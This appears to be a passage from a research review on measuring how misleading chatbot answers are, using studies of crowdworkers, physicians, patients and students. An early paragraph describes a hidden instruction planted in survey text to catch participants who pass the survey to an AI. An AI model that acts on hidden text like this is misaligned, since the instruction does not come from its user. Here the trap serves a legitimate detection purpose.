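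No single check catches every crowdworker who uses AI. After their pilot, Rilla and colleagues added several safeguards to the main study, including an instruction in text that only software would normally read. Sixteen participants followed it, but a standard bot-detection service flagged only two of them. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) similarly concluded that removing bogus respondents from opinion polls generally improves the data, but that no single method reliably solves the problem.

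The tools are even weaker for estimates and choices. Prolific's detector of AI-written text covers only open-ended answers, so it would not check responses to a slider or a multiple-choice question. Researchers can record when participants leave the survey page, but people leave for many reasons. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, this sign alone produced many false alarms and missed many suspected AI users. The threat of losing pay also does little to deter AI use. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers virtually always paid for AI-assisted submissions, even when their instructions had prohibited AI.

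Countermeasures can also change how people read. Direct requests not to use AI made summaries slightly worse, with 5.8% less of the essential information by one measure, even among summaries that the classifier attributed to people. Rilla and colleagues warn that reminders about AI can make participants suspicious. This matters more in a study of misleading AI answers than in most others, because someone who has just read a warning about AI may distrust the chatbot's answer when a patient would not. The warning itself could then lower the controlled score. Researchers could test this by randomly giving the warning to half of each group. Showing the answer as an image prevents participants from copying a sentence to look it up, as a real user could.

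Researchers can also accept some AI use and calculate how much it could change their results. Suppose a study finds a controlled score of 0.27. If AI-assisted people have a controlled score of 0 and are otherwise typical, the score among people without AI is 0.27 / (1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of the panel that had AI help. The score is 0.273 if 1% had help, 0.30 if 10% did and 0.41 if 34% did. In all three cases, the answer still misleads people on average. To say how much it misleads them, researchers need a better estimate of *a* for that study, and most studies don't collect one.

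## Experiments with domain experts

Most crowdworkers know little about the subjects they are asked about, while many AI answers go to people who know a lot, such as doctors and programmers. An answer that misleads few crowdworkers may or may not mislead even fewer experts, depending on how it misleads.

### Three ways that knowledge matters

Experts can reject a false claim that lay readers believe. Suppose a chatbot tells someone with flu that antibiotics will help her recover sooner. A pharmacist knows that flu is viral and that antibiotics act only on bacteria. If 60% of lay readers believe the claim after reading the answer, compared with 35% after reading a neutral one, the controlled score among lay readers is 0.25. If 2% of pharmacists believe it whichever answer they read, their controlled score is 0.

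Experts can also supply a fact that an answer omits. Suppose a chatbot writes, "The test detects 9 in 10 cases of the disease and gives a false alarm in only 1 in 10 healthy people." Many lay readers will conclude that someone with a positive result has a 90% chance of having the disease. A doctor may know that only 1 in 100 people who take the test have it. Of 1,000 people tested, 10 are ill and 9 of them test positive, while 990 are healthy and 99 of them test positive. The chance is therefore 9 in 108, or about 8%. The doctor will avoid the lay readers' mistake only if she does this calculation instead of trusting her first impression.

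Knowledge can also lead an expert to an inference that a lay reader wouldn't draw. Suppose a chatbot summarises a trial in which patients in group A lived an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis and those in group B 7.5 months, and adds that the difference was "not statistically significant". By convention, a difference is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. A larger p-value does not show that there was no effect, and it doesn't change how long the patients in the trial lived.

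When a researcher asks which of the two groups lived longer on average, the correct answer is A. Lay readers can compare the two numbers, but scientists may have learned to treat a non-significant difference as no difference. Suppose 5% of lay readers and 5% of scientists answer wrongly when the summary gives only the averages. If adding the phrase about non-significance raises these error rates to 10% for lay readers and 60% for scientists, the phrase has a controlled score of 0.05 among lay readers and 0.55 among scientists.

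### Whether "not significant" really misleads experts more

In *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, McShane and Gal (2016) put the question about the two averages, with a p-value of 0.27, to researchers in medicine, psychology, business, economics and other fields. A substantial majority disregarded or undervalued evidence that was not statistically significant. The effect was smaller, but still present, when researchers had to make a decision based on the evidence, particularly one that affected them personally. Undergraduates without statistical training were less likely to make these errors, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *A weapon of math destruction* (2017).

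Outside medicine, these surveys compared experts with lay readers, but they did not involve AI. There is less evidence on programming, because no lay people attempted Wen and colleagues' programming task.

The lay readers' advantage seems fragile. *Which Type of Statistical Uncertainty Helps Evidence-Based Policymaking?* (2021), a survey experiment in Ireland, gave participants a brief explanation of p-values and the 5% convention. Those who then learned that a result was not significant were more likely to see it as evidence of no effect. The explanation may account for the difference from McShane and Gal's undergraduates. If so, a chatbot that explains p-values could teach lay readers to make the scientists' mistake. Lay readers could also misread "no significant difference" if a chatbot leaves out the averages, because in everyday English the phrase means no important difference. The example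 therefore works only for an answer that includes the averages and does not explain the convention.

More training doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017) describes a test in which psychology students and staff judged six statements about a result with a p-value of 0.01. All six were false, and the instructions warned that this was possible. None of the 44 students rejected all six, compared with 4 of the 39 staff who did not teach statistics and 6 of the 30 who did. On average, the students rejected 3.5 statements and the statistics teachers 4.1, while tossing a coin for each statement would reject three.

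*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of more than 15,000 students, clinicians, researchers and statisticians, and finds that misunderstandings of these statistics were widespread in every group. It excludes studies of laypeople, so it can't show whether these groups do better than laypeople. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* estimates that 81% of published psychology articles that discussed a non-significant effect may have treated it as no effect.

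Plainer wording can help lay readers. In a US trial reported in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, adults read about whether wearing glasses reduces the chance of catching COVID-19. When the uncertainty was described in plain language, 89% recognised that not enough was known, compared with 67% when it was not. It is less clear what would help trained readers. Medical students often took "statistically significant" to mean that an effect was large and clinically relevant, and *Not a panacea* concludes that adding effect sizes was not enough to correct them.

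### Radiologists and other physicians

Experiments with wrong AI advice mostly concern the first of the three routes, in which an expert can reject a false claim. For *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues recruited physicians by emailing staff and residents at US and Canadian hospitals. The task was to diagnose patients from chest X-rays. The 138 radiologists were experts in this task. The other 127 participants worked in internal or emergency medicine, where physicians often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them.

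Each physician reviewed eight cases, with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis for each. Six of the suggestions were right and two were wrong. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but the researchers told each participant, at random, that they came from either an AI system called CHEST-AI or an experienced radiologist.

Of the radiologists, 27.5% made the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and 28.3% rejected the wrong advice both times. The remaining 44.2% must have been wrong once, so radiologists were wrong in about 50% of the cases with wrong advice. Among the other physicians, 41.7% were wrong both times and 17.3% neither time, which gives an error rate of about 62%. The true rates could be higher, because the researchers counted any rejection of wrong advice as a correct diagnosis, even if the physician proposed a different wrong diagnosis.

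By the raw score, expertise offered some protection. But the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice was similar for both groups, at about 40 percentage points for radiologists and 38 for the other physicians. No group worked without advice, so the harm of wrong advice can't be separated from the benefit of right advice, which could have helped the less specialised physicians more. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found such a benefit.

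Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they were just as likely to follow it. A researcher who had measured only their opinion of the AI would have underestimated how easily they could be misled.

The same physicians could also have had quite different error rates on a different set of eight cases. They did fairly well on one case even with wrong advice, but wrong advice lowered their accuracy much more on two cases where the abnormality was in a part of the X-ray that readers often overlook.

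### Physicians who could consult ChatGPT

Gaube and colleagues showed every participant the advice, but doctors who use a chatbot decide when to consult it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which physicians could choose whether to consult the AI. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. The trial ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025, and all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

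The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group a participant was in, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% of cases with flawed ones.

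These averages include the three cases with sound recommendations. If the errors affected only the other three cases, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the errors affected only these participants, they lowered their scores on those cases by about 40 points. That is similar to the gap between right and wrong advice in the X-ray experiment, though the tasks and scoring differ too much for a close comparison.

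A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three of six cases. Some also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations. Experts' scores, like crowdworkers', therefore depend partly on what they see alongside the answer.

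### Clinicians whose AI withheld its predictions

Unlike these two experiments, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) measured how physicians perform without AI. In it, 259 clinicians in nine US states treated patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

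Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with an AI that estimated how likely each condition was. In three of those six, at least one estimate was usually wrong. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all the estimates or a message that "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. Hiding estimates that could do harm is called selective prediction. The percentages below show how often clinicians made the correct treatment decision for conditions where the AI's estimate was wrong.

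| Clinicians | Without AI | Bad estimate shown | Bad estimate withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (259) | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Physicians (191) | 62% | 52% | 54% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants (66) | 66% | 48% | 61% |
| Had used decision support tools (78) | 61% | 52% | 61% |
| Had not used them (181) | 64% | 52% | 55% |

If a wrong decision counts as distance 1, the bad estimates have a controlled score of 0.50 − 0.38 = 0.12. This isn't quite the same as one from a randomised comparison. Everyone worked without AI first and nobody continued without it, so practice or tiredness could have affected the result.

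The message that replaced the bad estimates is closer to an answer that misleads without containing an error. It made no claim about the patient, and clinicians had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean the condition was absent. Yet they failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing estimate as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, or that the conditions with estimates came to mind more easily. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. The fall was not statistically significant, but this does not show that the message was harmless.

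### Task knowledge, seniority and experience with AI

"Expertise" can mean knowing the task, having practised for many years or being used to AI, and a panel might match target users in one respect but not the others. Gaube and colleagues compared radiologists with other physicians, whose knowledge of the task differed, but the groups also differed in seniority. The radiologists had about 7 years of experience on average and the other physicians fewer than 5. Radiologists with more experience tended to be more accurate overall. But neither years of practice nor self-reported knowledge of AI significantly predicted who would always follow wrong advice.

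In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, bad AI estimates lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter medical training, and by 10 points among physicians. Without AI, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants were at least as accurate as the physicians. A researcher who matched a panel to target users on unaided accuracy alone could therefore miss a difference in how readily the two groups follow an AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians who usually work under a physician's supervision may be less confident in their own judgment. The comparison was exploratory, and the margins of error are wide enough that the true difference could be small.

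Experience with AI seemed to matter more when the AI withheld its bad estimates than when clinicians saw them. Seeing them lowered accuracy by 9 points among clinicians who had used decision support tools and 12 points among those who hadn't. When the AI withheld them, experienced clinicians did as well as they had alone, while the others remained 9 points below their unaided accuracy. But experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, and "decision support tools" can include software without AI. Participants in the ChatGPT trial could be misled despite 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

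### Whether a panel gives an upper bound

Researchers who can't recruit experts sometimes argue that a crowdworker panel gives an upper bound on an answer's score among experts. Crowdworkers know less, so an answer that scores 0.10 among them should score at most 0.10 among experts. The experiments provide some support for this. Radiologists made fewer errors after wrong advice than other physicians did, and in the respiratory study physicians lost less accuracy than clinicians with shorter training. But these comparisons are between professionals, so they are only weak evidence about how crowdworkers compare with experts.

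The bound is most plausible when an answer contains a claim that experts recognise as false or omits a fact that they already know. In the stroke drug example, a pharmacist's knowledge of the base rate limits how wrong her belief can be, whatever she reads. The bound fails for a phrase that only trained readers misinterpret, such as "not statistically significant". A panel could give such a phrase a controlled score near zero, and a developer would wrongly conclude that the phrase was safe to use in answers for scientists.

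Even without technical language, the bound can fail because people who would be wrong anyway have little accuracy to lose. If distances lie between 0 and 1, the controlled score can't exceed 1 minus the raw score in the neutral group. Suppose crowdworkers and radiologists choose one of four diagnoses for a chest X-ray, and crowdworkers can only guess. The figures below are invented.

| Receivers | Raw score, no advice | Raw score, wrong advice | Controlled score |
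|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Radiologists | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Crowdworkers have the higher raw score, so the panel gives a valid upper bound on how many radiologists will be wrong after reading the advice. But the advice harms radiologists more than it harms crowdworkers, so the panel's controlled score of 0.20 is too low to be an upper bound on the harm to radiologists.

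A study of mammograms suggests that the most skilled readers can lose more from computer support. According to *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed data on 50 professionals who read 180 mammograms with and without such support. The software raised the detection rate of the 44 less skilled readers by 1.6 percentage points on 45 relatively easy cancers, but lowered that of the six most skilled by 14.5 points on 15 relatively difficult ones.

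The finding is based on only six people, and the 95% confidence interval for their loss is 3.4 to 25.7 points. The two results also concern different cancers. The software had detected most of the easy ones, and the less skilled readers may have missed many of the difficult ones even without it. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with a general rule that skill protects people from bad advice.

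A researcher who wants to use the panel's score as an upper bound therefore needs to check what experts would infer from the answer. Asking five or ten experts to say in their own words what they conclude from it could reveal a misreading that no crowdworker would make, and would cost far less than a full experiment.

### Finding real experts on a platform

Researchers can also look for experts within a panel by filtering for a reported occupation. The rarer the occupation, the more false reports distort the sample. Suppose a platform has 10,000 members, of whom 50 are pharmacists, and 1% of the rest claim to be pharmacists because specialist studies pay more. The filter then selects 50 real pharmacists and about 100 impostors. If an answer has a controlled score of 0.05 among pharmacists and 0.40 among the impostors, the sample's score is (0.05 + 2 × 0.40) / 3, or about 0.28, which makes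 pharmacists appear far easier to mislead than they are. False reports can also make experts appear harder to mislead. With the earlier scores for "not statistically significant", a sample that was one third scientists and two thirds impostors would score 0.22 instead of 0.55.

Checking identity documents does not catch false claims about occupation, since a passport doesn't show whether someone is a pharmacist. Broad categories are a problem even when participants answer honestly, because "works in healthcare" could describe a surgeon or a hospital receptionist. The X-ray experiment suggests that even "physician" is too broad for some tasks.

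Recruiting through hospitals is safer but not foolproof. Jabbour and colleagues asked physicians at each hospital to invite their colleagues, and offered a $50 gift card. Thirteen people finished unusually quickly at an odd hour, and the researchers excluded them after none replied to a request to verify their medical training. An impostor who worked at a normal pace during the day might have gone unnoticed.

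This study and the one by Gaube and colleagues both asked people to confirm their profession at the start and ended the survey for those who said no. An impostor can easily tell which answer such a question requires. It is better to ask for people's occupation among several other questions, before they know what the study requires. The ChatGPT trial recruited physicians registered with Pakistan's medical council, who took part in person or by video call. An impostor would find it much harder to get into a study run this way. Researchers can also test people's knowledge, but impostors can use a chatbot to help them pass, and a hard test may exclude real practitioners who are weaker than their colleagues and perhaps easier to mislead.

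### What a small expert sample can show

Verifying experts takes time, so studies of them tend to be small. Suppose a researcher shows an answer to 20 verified pharmacists and none of them is misled. If the answer would mislead 14% of all pharmacists, a sample of 20 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them, so the researcher can't rule out that the answer misleads one pharmacist in eight.

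Small effects are even harder to detect. Suppose an AI's bad advice raises the share of wrong decisions from 38% to 50%, as in the respiratory study, and each expert makes one decision. With 20 experts in each group, the difference would be statistically significant only about one time in eight. A researcher would need about 265 experts in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result. If she runs the small study and reports "no statistically significant effect", many colleagues may conclude that the advice is harmless.

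Giving each expert several cases provides more data per person, which is why 44 physicians were enough to detect a 14-point effect in the ChatGPT trial. But decisions by the same person tend to resemble one another, so giving one person six cases provides less information than giving six people one case each. Recruiting more physicians would not have shown how they respond to errors other than those in the three flawed cases.

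The experts who take part may also differ from their colleagues. About nine in ten of the clinicians in the respiratory study worked at university or academic hospitals, and Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaned towards less experienced physicians. These experts also didn't face the consequences of a real decision. The radiologists received a raffle entry and the respiratory clinicians a fixed gift card, so, like most crowdworkers, they earned nothing extra for being right.

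## Studies of patients and students

Few people who ask a chatbot about an illness or a maths problem are experts. A patient may know no more medicine than a crowdworker, but the patient is ill or worried about being ill. A student will have to manage without the chatbot in the exam. Researchers have studied how both groups use AI but have seldom measured what AI answers led patients or students to believe, so much of the evidence on whether those answers mislead people is indirect.

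### Crowdworkers who play patients

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is a widely cited experiment on medical advice from chatbots that used crowdworkers rather than patients. It recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific between August and October 2024, with demographic quotas, and paid them £2.25 each. Participants worked through up to two of ten medical scenarios as though they were the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered.

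Three groups had a chatbot built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and didn't know which. The fourth, a control group, could use whatever they would use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If the chatbot users named a relevant condition a third of the time, the control group did so about 47% of the time.

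The conversations show where the models' knowledge was lost. The table gives the share of cases in which a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Model | Model alone | Conversation with participant | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

With GPT-4o, the share fell by 29 points because some conversations never mentioned a relevant condition, and by a further 31 points or more because some participants left the condition out of their answers. The second figure may be an underestimate, since some participants could have named a condition that the chatbot never mentioned.

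Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the participant added more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Participants also struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. The models' responses included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists were similar, with 38.7% of the conditions correct.

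### Why the result is not a misleadingness score

Participants in this experiment could go wrong because they described the symptoms badly, the chatbot misled them, or they ignored good advice. The 34.5% therefore measures how well people use a chatbot, and the share of failures caused by misleading answers is unknown.

Some answers could have misled people. Two participants given a scenario about bleeding around the brain sent GPT-4o very similar messages. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. But even here the participants' messages were part of the cause, because only the second participant said the headache came on suddenly.

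These data also cannot be used to calculate a controlled misleadingness score, because each participant read a different conversation, which they had partly shaped, and the control group read health websites instead of a neutral answer. The comparison shows whether a chatbot works better than what people would otherwise use, which matters to a health service deciding whether to offer one.

Bean and colleagues used invented cases to limit the risk to participants, and they acknowledge that this meant studying the public "without taking into account participants' feelings of urgency and stress". They describe their results as a lower bound on performance because newer or specialised models would probably have more medical knowledge, but they say it is unclear whether that would help users. The results support this doubt, because the models they tested already had far more medical knowledge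 than participants managed to get from them.

When the researchers had a language model play the patient in place of the crowdworkers, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and how well it did in a scenario was unrelated to how well people did. A panel with many AI agent respondents would therefore have made the chatbots look much more helpful to the public than they were.

### Patients with real appointments

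Several recent studies involve people with a real health need. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 adults with urgent care appointments at an American academic medical centre described their symptoms to AMIE, an experimental diagnostic chatbot, up to five days before the visit. Human supervisors watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. Patients were highly satisfied, and their attitudes towards AI improved afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE left patients better or worse informed.

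*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared patients' ratings with clinicians'. In the Google Health app, 802 American adults held 866 conversations with either a chatbot designed to prepare them for a medical appointment or a plain chatbot built on the same model. Patients felt better prepared with the specialised version, and clinicians who did not know which version they were reading also rated it higher. But the clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with the patients', so a patient's sense of being well prepared may be a poor guide to whether a clinician would approve of what she read. The study collected survey responses for only about half of the conversations, and patients who got little from the chatbot may have been less likely to reply.

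*Directional AI Advice* (2026) studied patients at a hospital in China, a setting closer to ordinary use. Researchers built a chatbot into the hospital's booking system and sent the link to randomly chosen patients right after they booked, on average one day before the visit. They can match each patient's chatbot use to hospital records. This design can show whether a chatbot changes what happens in the clinic, which no panel study can do.

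None of these three studies compares what patients believed with the truth. One reason is that it would be unethical to give someone with chest pain a misleading answer and wait to see what she does. An answer that misleads without containing an error would be easier to study. Half of the patients in a waiting room could read that a drug "halves the risk", and the other half could read the same result as a number of people per 1,000. The researcher could ask what they believe and then show everyone both versions before they see the doctor.

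Real patients may not represent the people who receive AI outputs either. Everyone in these three studies had already booked an appointment, but a falsely reassuring answer does most harm to someone who decides not to book one. Bean and colleagues' crowdworkers were not ill, but they did have to decide whether to book an appointment.

Researchers can also select participants by need without going through a clinic. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) reports a trial with 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never completed screening for bowel cancer. Messages from an AI raised their intention to take a stool test by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 7.5 points for material written by experts. These people were the right audience, but measuring their intentions can't establish whether the messages misled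 them, since a message that exaggerated the risk of cancer might have raised intentions even more.

Asking doctors to judge the answers leaves a different gap, because their ratings don't measure how patients understand or act on them. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team evaluated 888 chatbot answers to 222 questions. The team rated 21.6% to 43.2% of answers problematic, depending on the chatbot, and 5% to 13% unsafe. A patient might ignore an unsafe answer or misunderstand one that the physicians considered fine.

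### Experience of illness and medical care

Patients' expectations from earlier treatment can determine which advice they accept. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, studied a case in which common practice conflicts with medical guidelines. Doctors in India often prescribe antibiotics for colds, which antibiotics can't cure, and give injections that patients don't need. People who have had such treatment may distrust correct advice.

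The researchers approached 200 adults on a large campus in Bangalore, including engineers, drivers and kitchen staff. Participants were unpaid and took part in person. They compared pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a small child's diarrhoea and a tension headache. In the first phase, with 100 participants, one chatbot followed medical guidelines and the other recommended the usual local treatment, such as antibiotics for the cold. When asked whose advice they would accept, a majority chose the chatbot that departed from the guidelines.

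In the second phase, another 100 people compared the same bad advice with guideline advice that also addressed the local habit. For the cold, the guideline advice explained that antibiotics treat bacterial infections. Preferences shifted towards the correct advice among both more and less educated participants, so a single sentence addressing people's expectations could change which chatbot they trusted.

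The participants were not patients and the cases were hypothetical, so the study measures what people have learned to expect from doctors rather than how they respond when ill. Participants also said which advice they would accept, which is not quite the same as which advice they believed. But the study shows how a panel could lack an effect modifier. Crowdworkers in a country where doctors rarely prescribe antibiotics for colds would probably find the bad advice less convincing. An online panel would also exclude some of the people in this study, because the researchers read the conversations aloud, in any of four languages, to participants who were not comfortable reading.

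Raghunath and colleagues asked participants whether they or a close relative had had each illness in the past six months. Any panel study could include that question and use the answers to reweight its sample.

### Emotion and understanding of AI

Researchers have not settled how fear or hope affects the way patients read an AI answer. Bean and colleagues say their design left out urgency and stress, and none of the studies of real patients described here reports whether more worried people were easier to mislead. A researcher could ask patients how worried they are before they read an answer, which would at least show whether the score rises or falls with worry.

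Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, had 500 Prolific participants click through five prewritten chatbot conversations about subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness, based on posts in online health communities. Some participants first read cards explaining the risks of using language models for health information, while others saw only a standard disclaimer. The cards reduced trust in chatbots and changed people's preferences between chatbots and search engines for medical questions, but both groups still preferred chatbots for emotional companionship. This hints that it may be harder to warn people who want comfort than people who want facts, although the participants were reading about someone else's loneliness and may not have wanted comfort themselves.

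Zhou and colleagues also found that, without the risk cards, people who understood language models less well trusted them more and felt more confident about when to rely on them. This suggests that a panel that understands AI better than patients do would underestimate how much patients trust a chatbot. But Li and Aral found that frequent users of AI trusted AI answers more than other people did, and crowdworkers use chatbots a lot. Since frequent use and good understanding seem to have opposite effects on trust, researchers can't tell which way a panel's results are biased just from knowing that it is "experienced with AI". They would have to measure use and understanding separately.

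### Missing information and the chance to check

Bean and colleagues measured how often people leave out important symptoms, but only among people playing a role. They had the whole case in writing, whereas a real patient may not realise that a symptom matters. Real patients could also have an advantage. If a chatbot asks whether her stomach hurts more when she presses on it, a patient can check, while a crowdworker can only look for the answer in the written case.

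How a chatbot responds to an incomplete first message also matters. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases that begin vaguely and become alarming, and ran each on three models. In one case, the patient opens with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and later reveals that she has diabetes and has skipped her insulin, which can be life-threatening. In 9 of the 12 runs, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, no first reply asked about long-term illness or medication.

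A short instruction to ask questions first reduced the figure from 9 to 0, but even then only one of the three models asked about illness or medication in its first reply to the vomiting patient. Advice about bland food and small sips of water would be reasonable for most people who are vomiting, but it may badly mislead a patient who closes the chat after reading it. Hua and colleagues wrote the messages themselves, so their study does not show how often real patients start a chat this way or stop reading early.

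A panel study that shows participants a finished answer to a complete question misses the false beliefs that arise when patients give the AI too little information. If patients often do this, the study will tend to understate the harm. The size of the error depends on how often it happens, which researchers would have to measure in real conversations.

Unlike crowdworkers, patients with an appointment can ask a clinician, who may soon correct a false belief they mention. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), patients kept diaries about using language models during their medical care and gave interviews. They described using the models to put symptoms into words before a visit, structure their questions during it and follow up afterwards. Some said the models had encouraged them to ask doctors for clarification.

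However, none of these studies measured how many false beliefs doctors corrected. The average visit at the Chinese hospital lasts about nine minutes and patients rarely see the same specialist twice, so some mistakes will go unnoticed. A misleading answer can also lead patients to cancel the appointment where a doctor might have corrected it. Suppose an answer misleads 30 of 100 patients with appointments, and doctors correct half of the misled patients they see. If all 30 attend, 15 remain misled. If the answer reassures 10 of the 30 so much that they cancel, doctors see only 20 and correct 10, so 20 remain misled.

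For health answers in general, it is unknown whether a panel's score is too high or too low. Patients may leave out symptoms that a written case would include, which would make the score too low, but they may also read more carefully or have a doctor correct them, which would make it too high. The error is easier to predict when bad advice matches local medical habits, since a panel recruited elsewhere will probably underestimate how many patients accept it.

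### A maths tutor that was right half the time

Schools make it easier to study target users, because the students are already in one place and take tests anyway. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave AI tutors to nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey. The experiment ran for four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023 and covered about 15% of the term's maths curriculum.

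In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students solved practice problems and then took an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both parts counted towards students' grades. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of help during practice. Some had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chat interface to GPT-4 much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, whose hidden prompt contained the correct solution and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

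| Help during practice | Practice score (0 to 1) | Exam score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base | 0.421 | 0.267 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.645 | 0.317 |

Each score for the two tutors is the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores. Students who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less.

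According to a 2024 draft of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the researchers asked GPT Base each of the 57 practice problems ten times, using the students' most common message, "What is the answer?" It answered correctly only 51% of the time, used a wrong method 42% of the time, and made an arithmetic mistake 8% of the time.

The draft estimates how these errors affected the students' practice scores. The estimates amount to a formula for the effect of GPT Base compared with having only a textbook:

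effect on practice score = 0.362 − 0.448 × *L* − 0.492 × *A*

*L* is how often the tutor used a wrong method on the problem, and *A* is how often it made an arithmetic mistake. At the average error rates, the effect is 0.362 − 0.448 × 0.42 − 0.492 × 0.08, or about 0.135, which agrees with the overall gain in practice scores. If the tutor always used a wrong method but made no arithmetic mistakes, the effect would be 0.362 − 0.448 = −0.086, so students would have done better without it. If distance from the truth is defined as 1 minus the score, this tutor would have a controlled score of 0.086.

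That may still overstate how many students the tutor misled, because a student can copy a wrong answer without believing it. Bastani and colleagues point out that high-school students know arithmetic fairly well and should catch arithmetic mistakes more easily than wrong methods. But both kinds of error lowered practice scores by similar amounts, which suggests that many students copied the answers without following the steps.

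The exam is a better test of what students believed. If a wrong method had misled them, they should have done worse on the matching exam problem, and the researchers found no evidence that they did. But the estimate is not precise enough to show that the errors were harmless. When GPT Base always used a wrong method on a problem, the estimated extra effect on the exam score was −0.029, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.05, which is compatible with a loss of ten points out of 100.

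Bastani and colleagues conclude that GPT Base harmed students mostly by acting as a "crutch" that spared them the effort of learning. A study that measured only false beliefs would miss this harm, because a tutor that always gave the right answer could have an excellent misleadingness score and still leave students worse prepared for an exam.

### Errors planted in a chatbot's teaching

GPT Base made its own mistakes, and more of them on harder problems, whereas researchers who plant errors can choose what is wrong and who sees it. For *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), Tiffany Li of Stevens Institute of Technology and her colleagues built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants were a mix of college students and adult learners, so the sample lies somewhere between a class and a panel. Participants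 also had an online textbook and a search engine, and could earn a small bonus for reporting errors.

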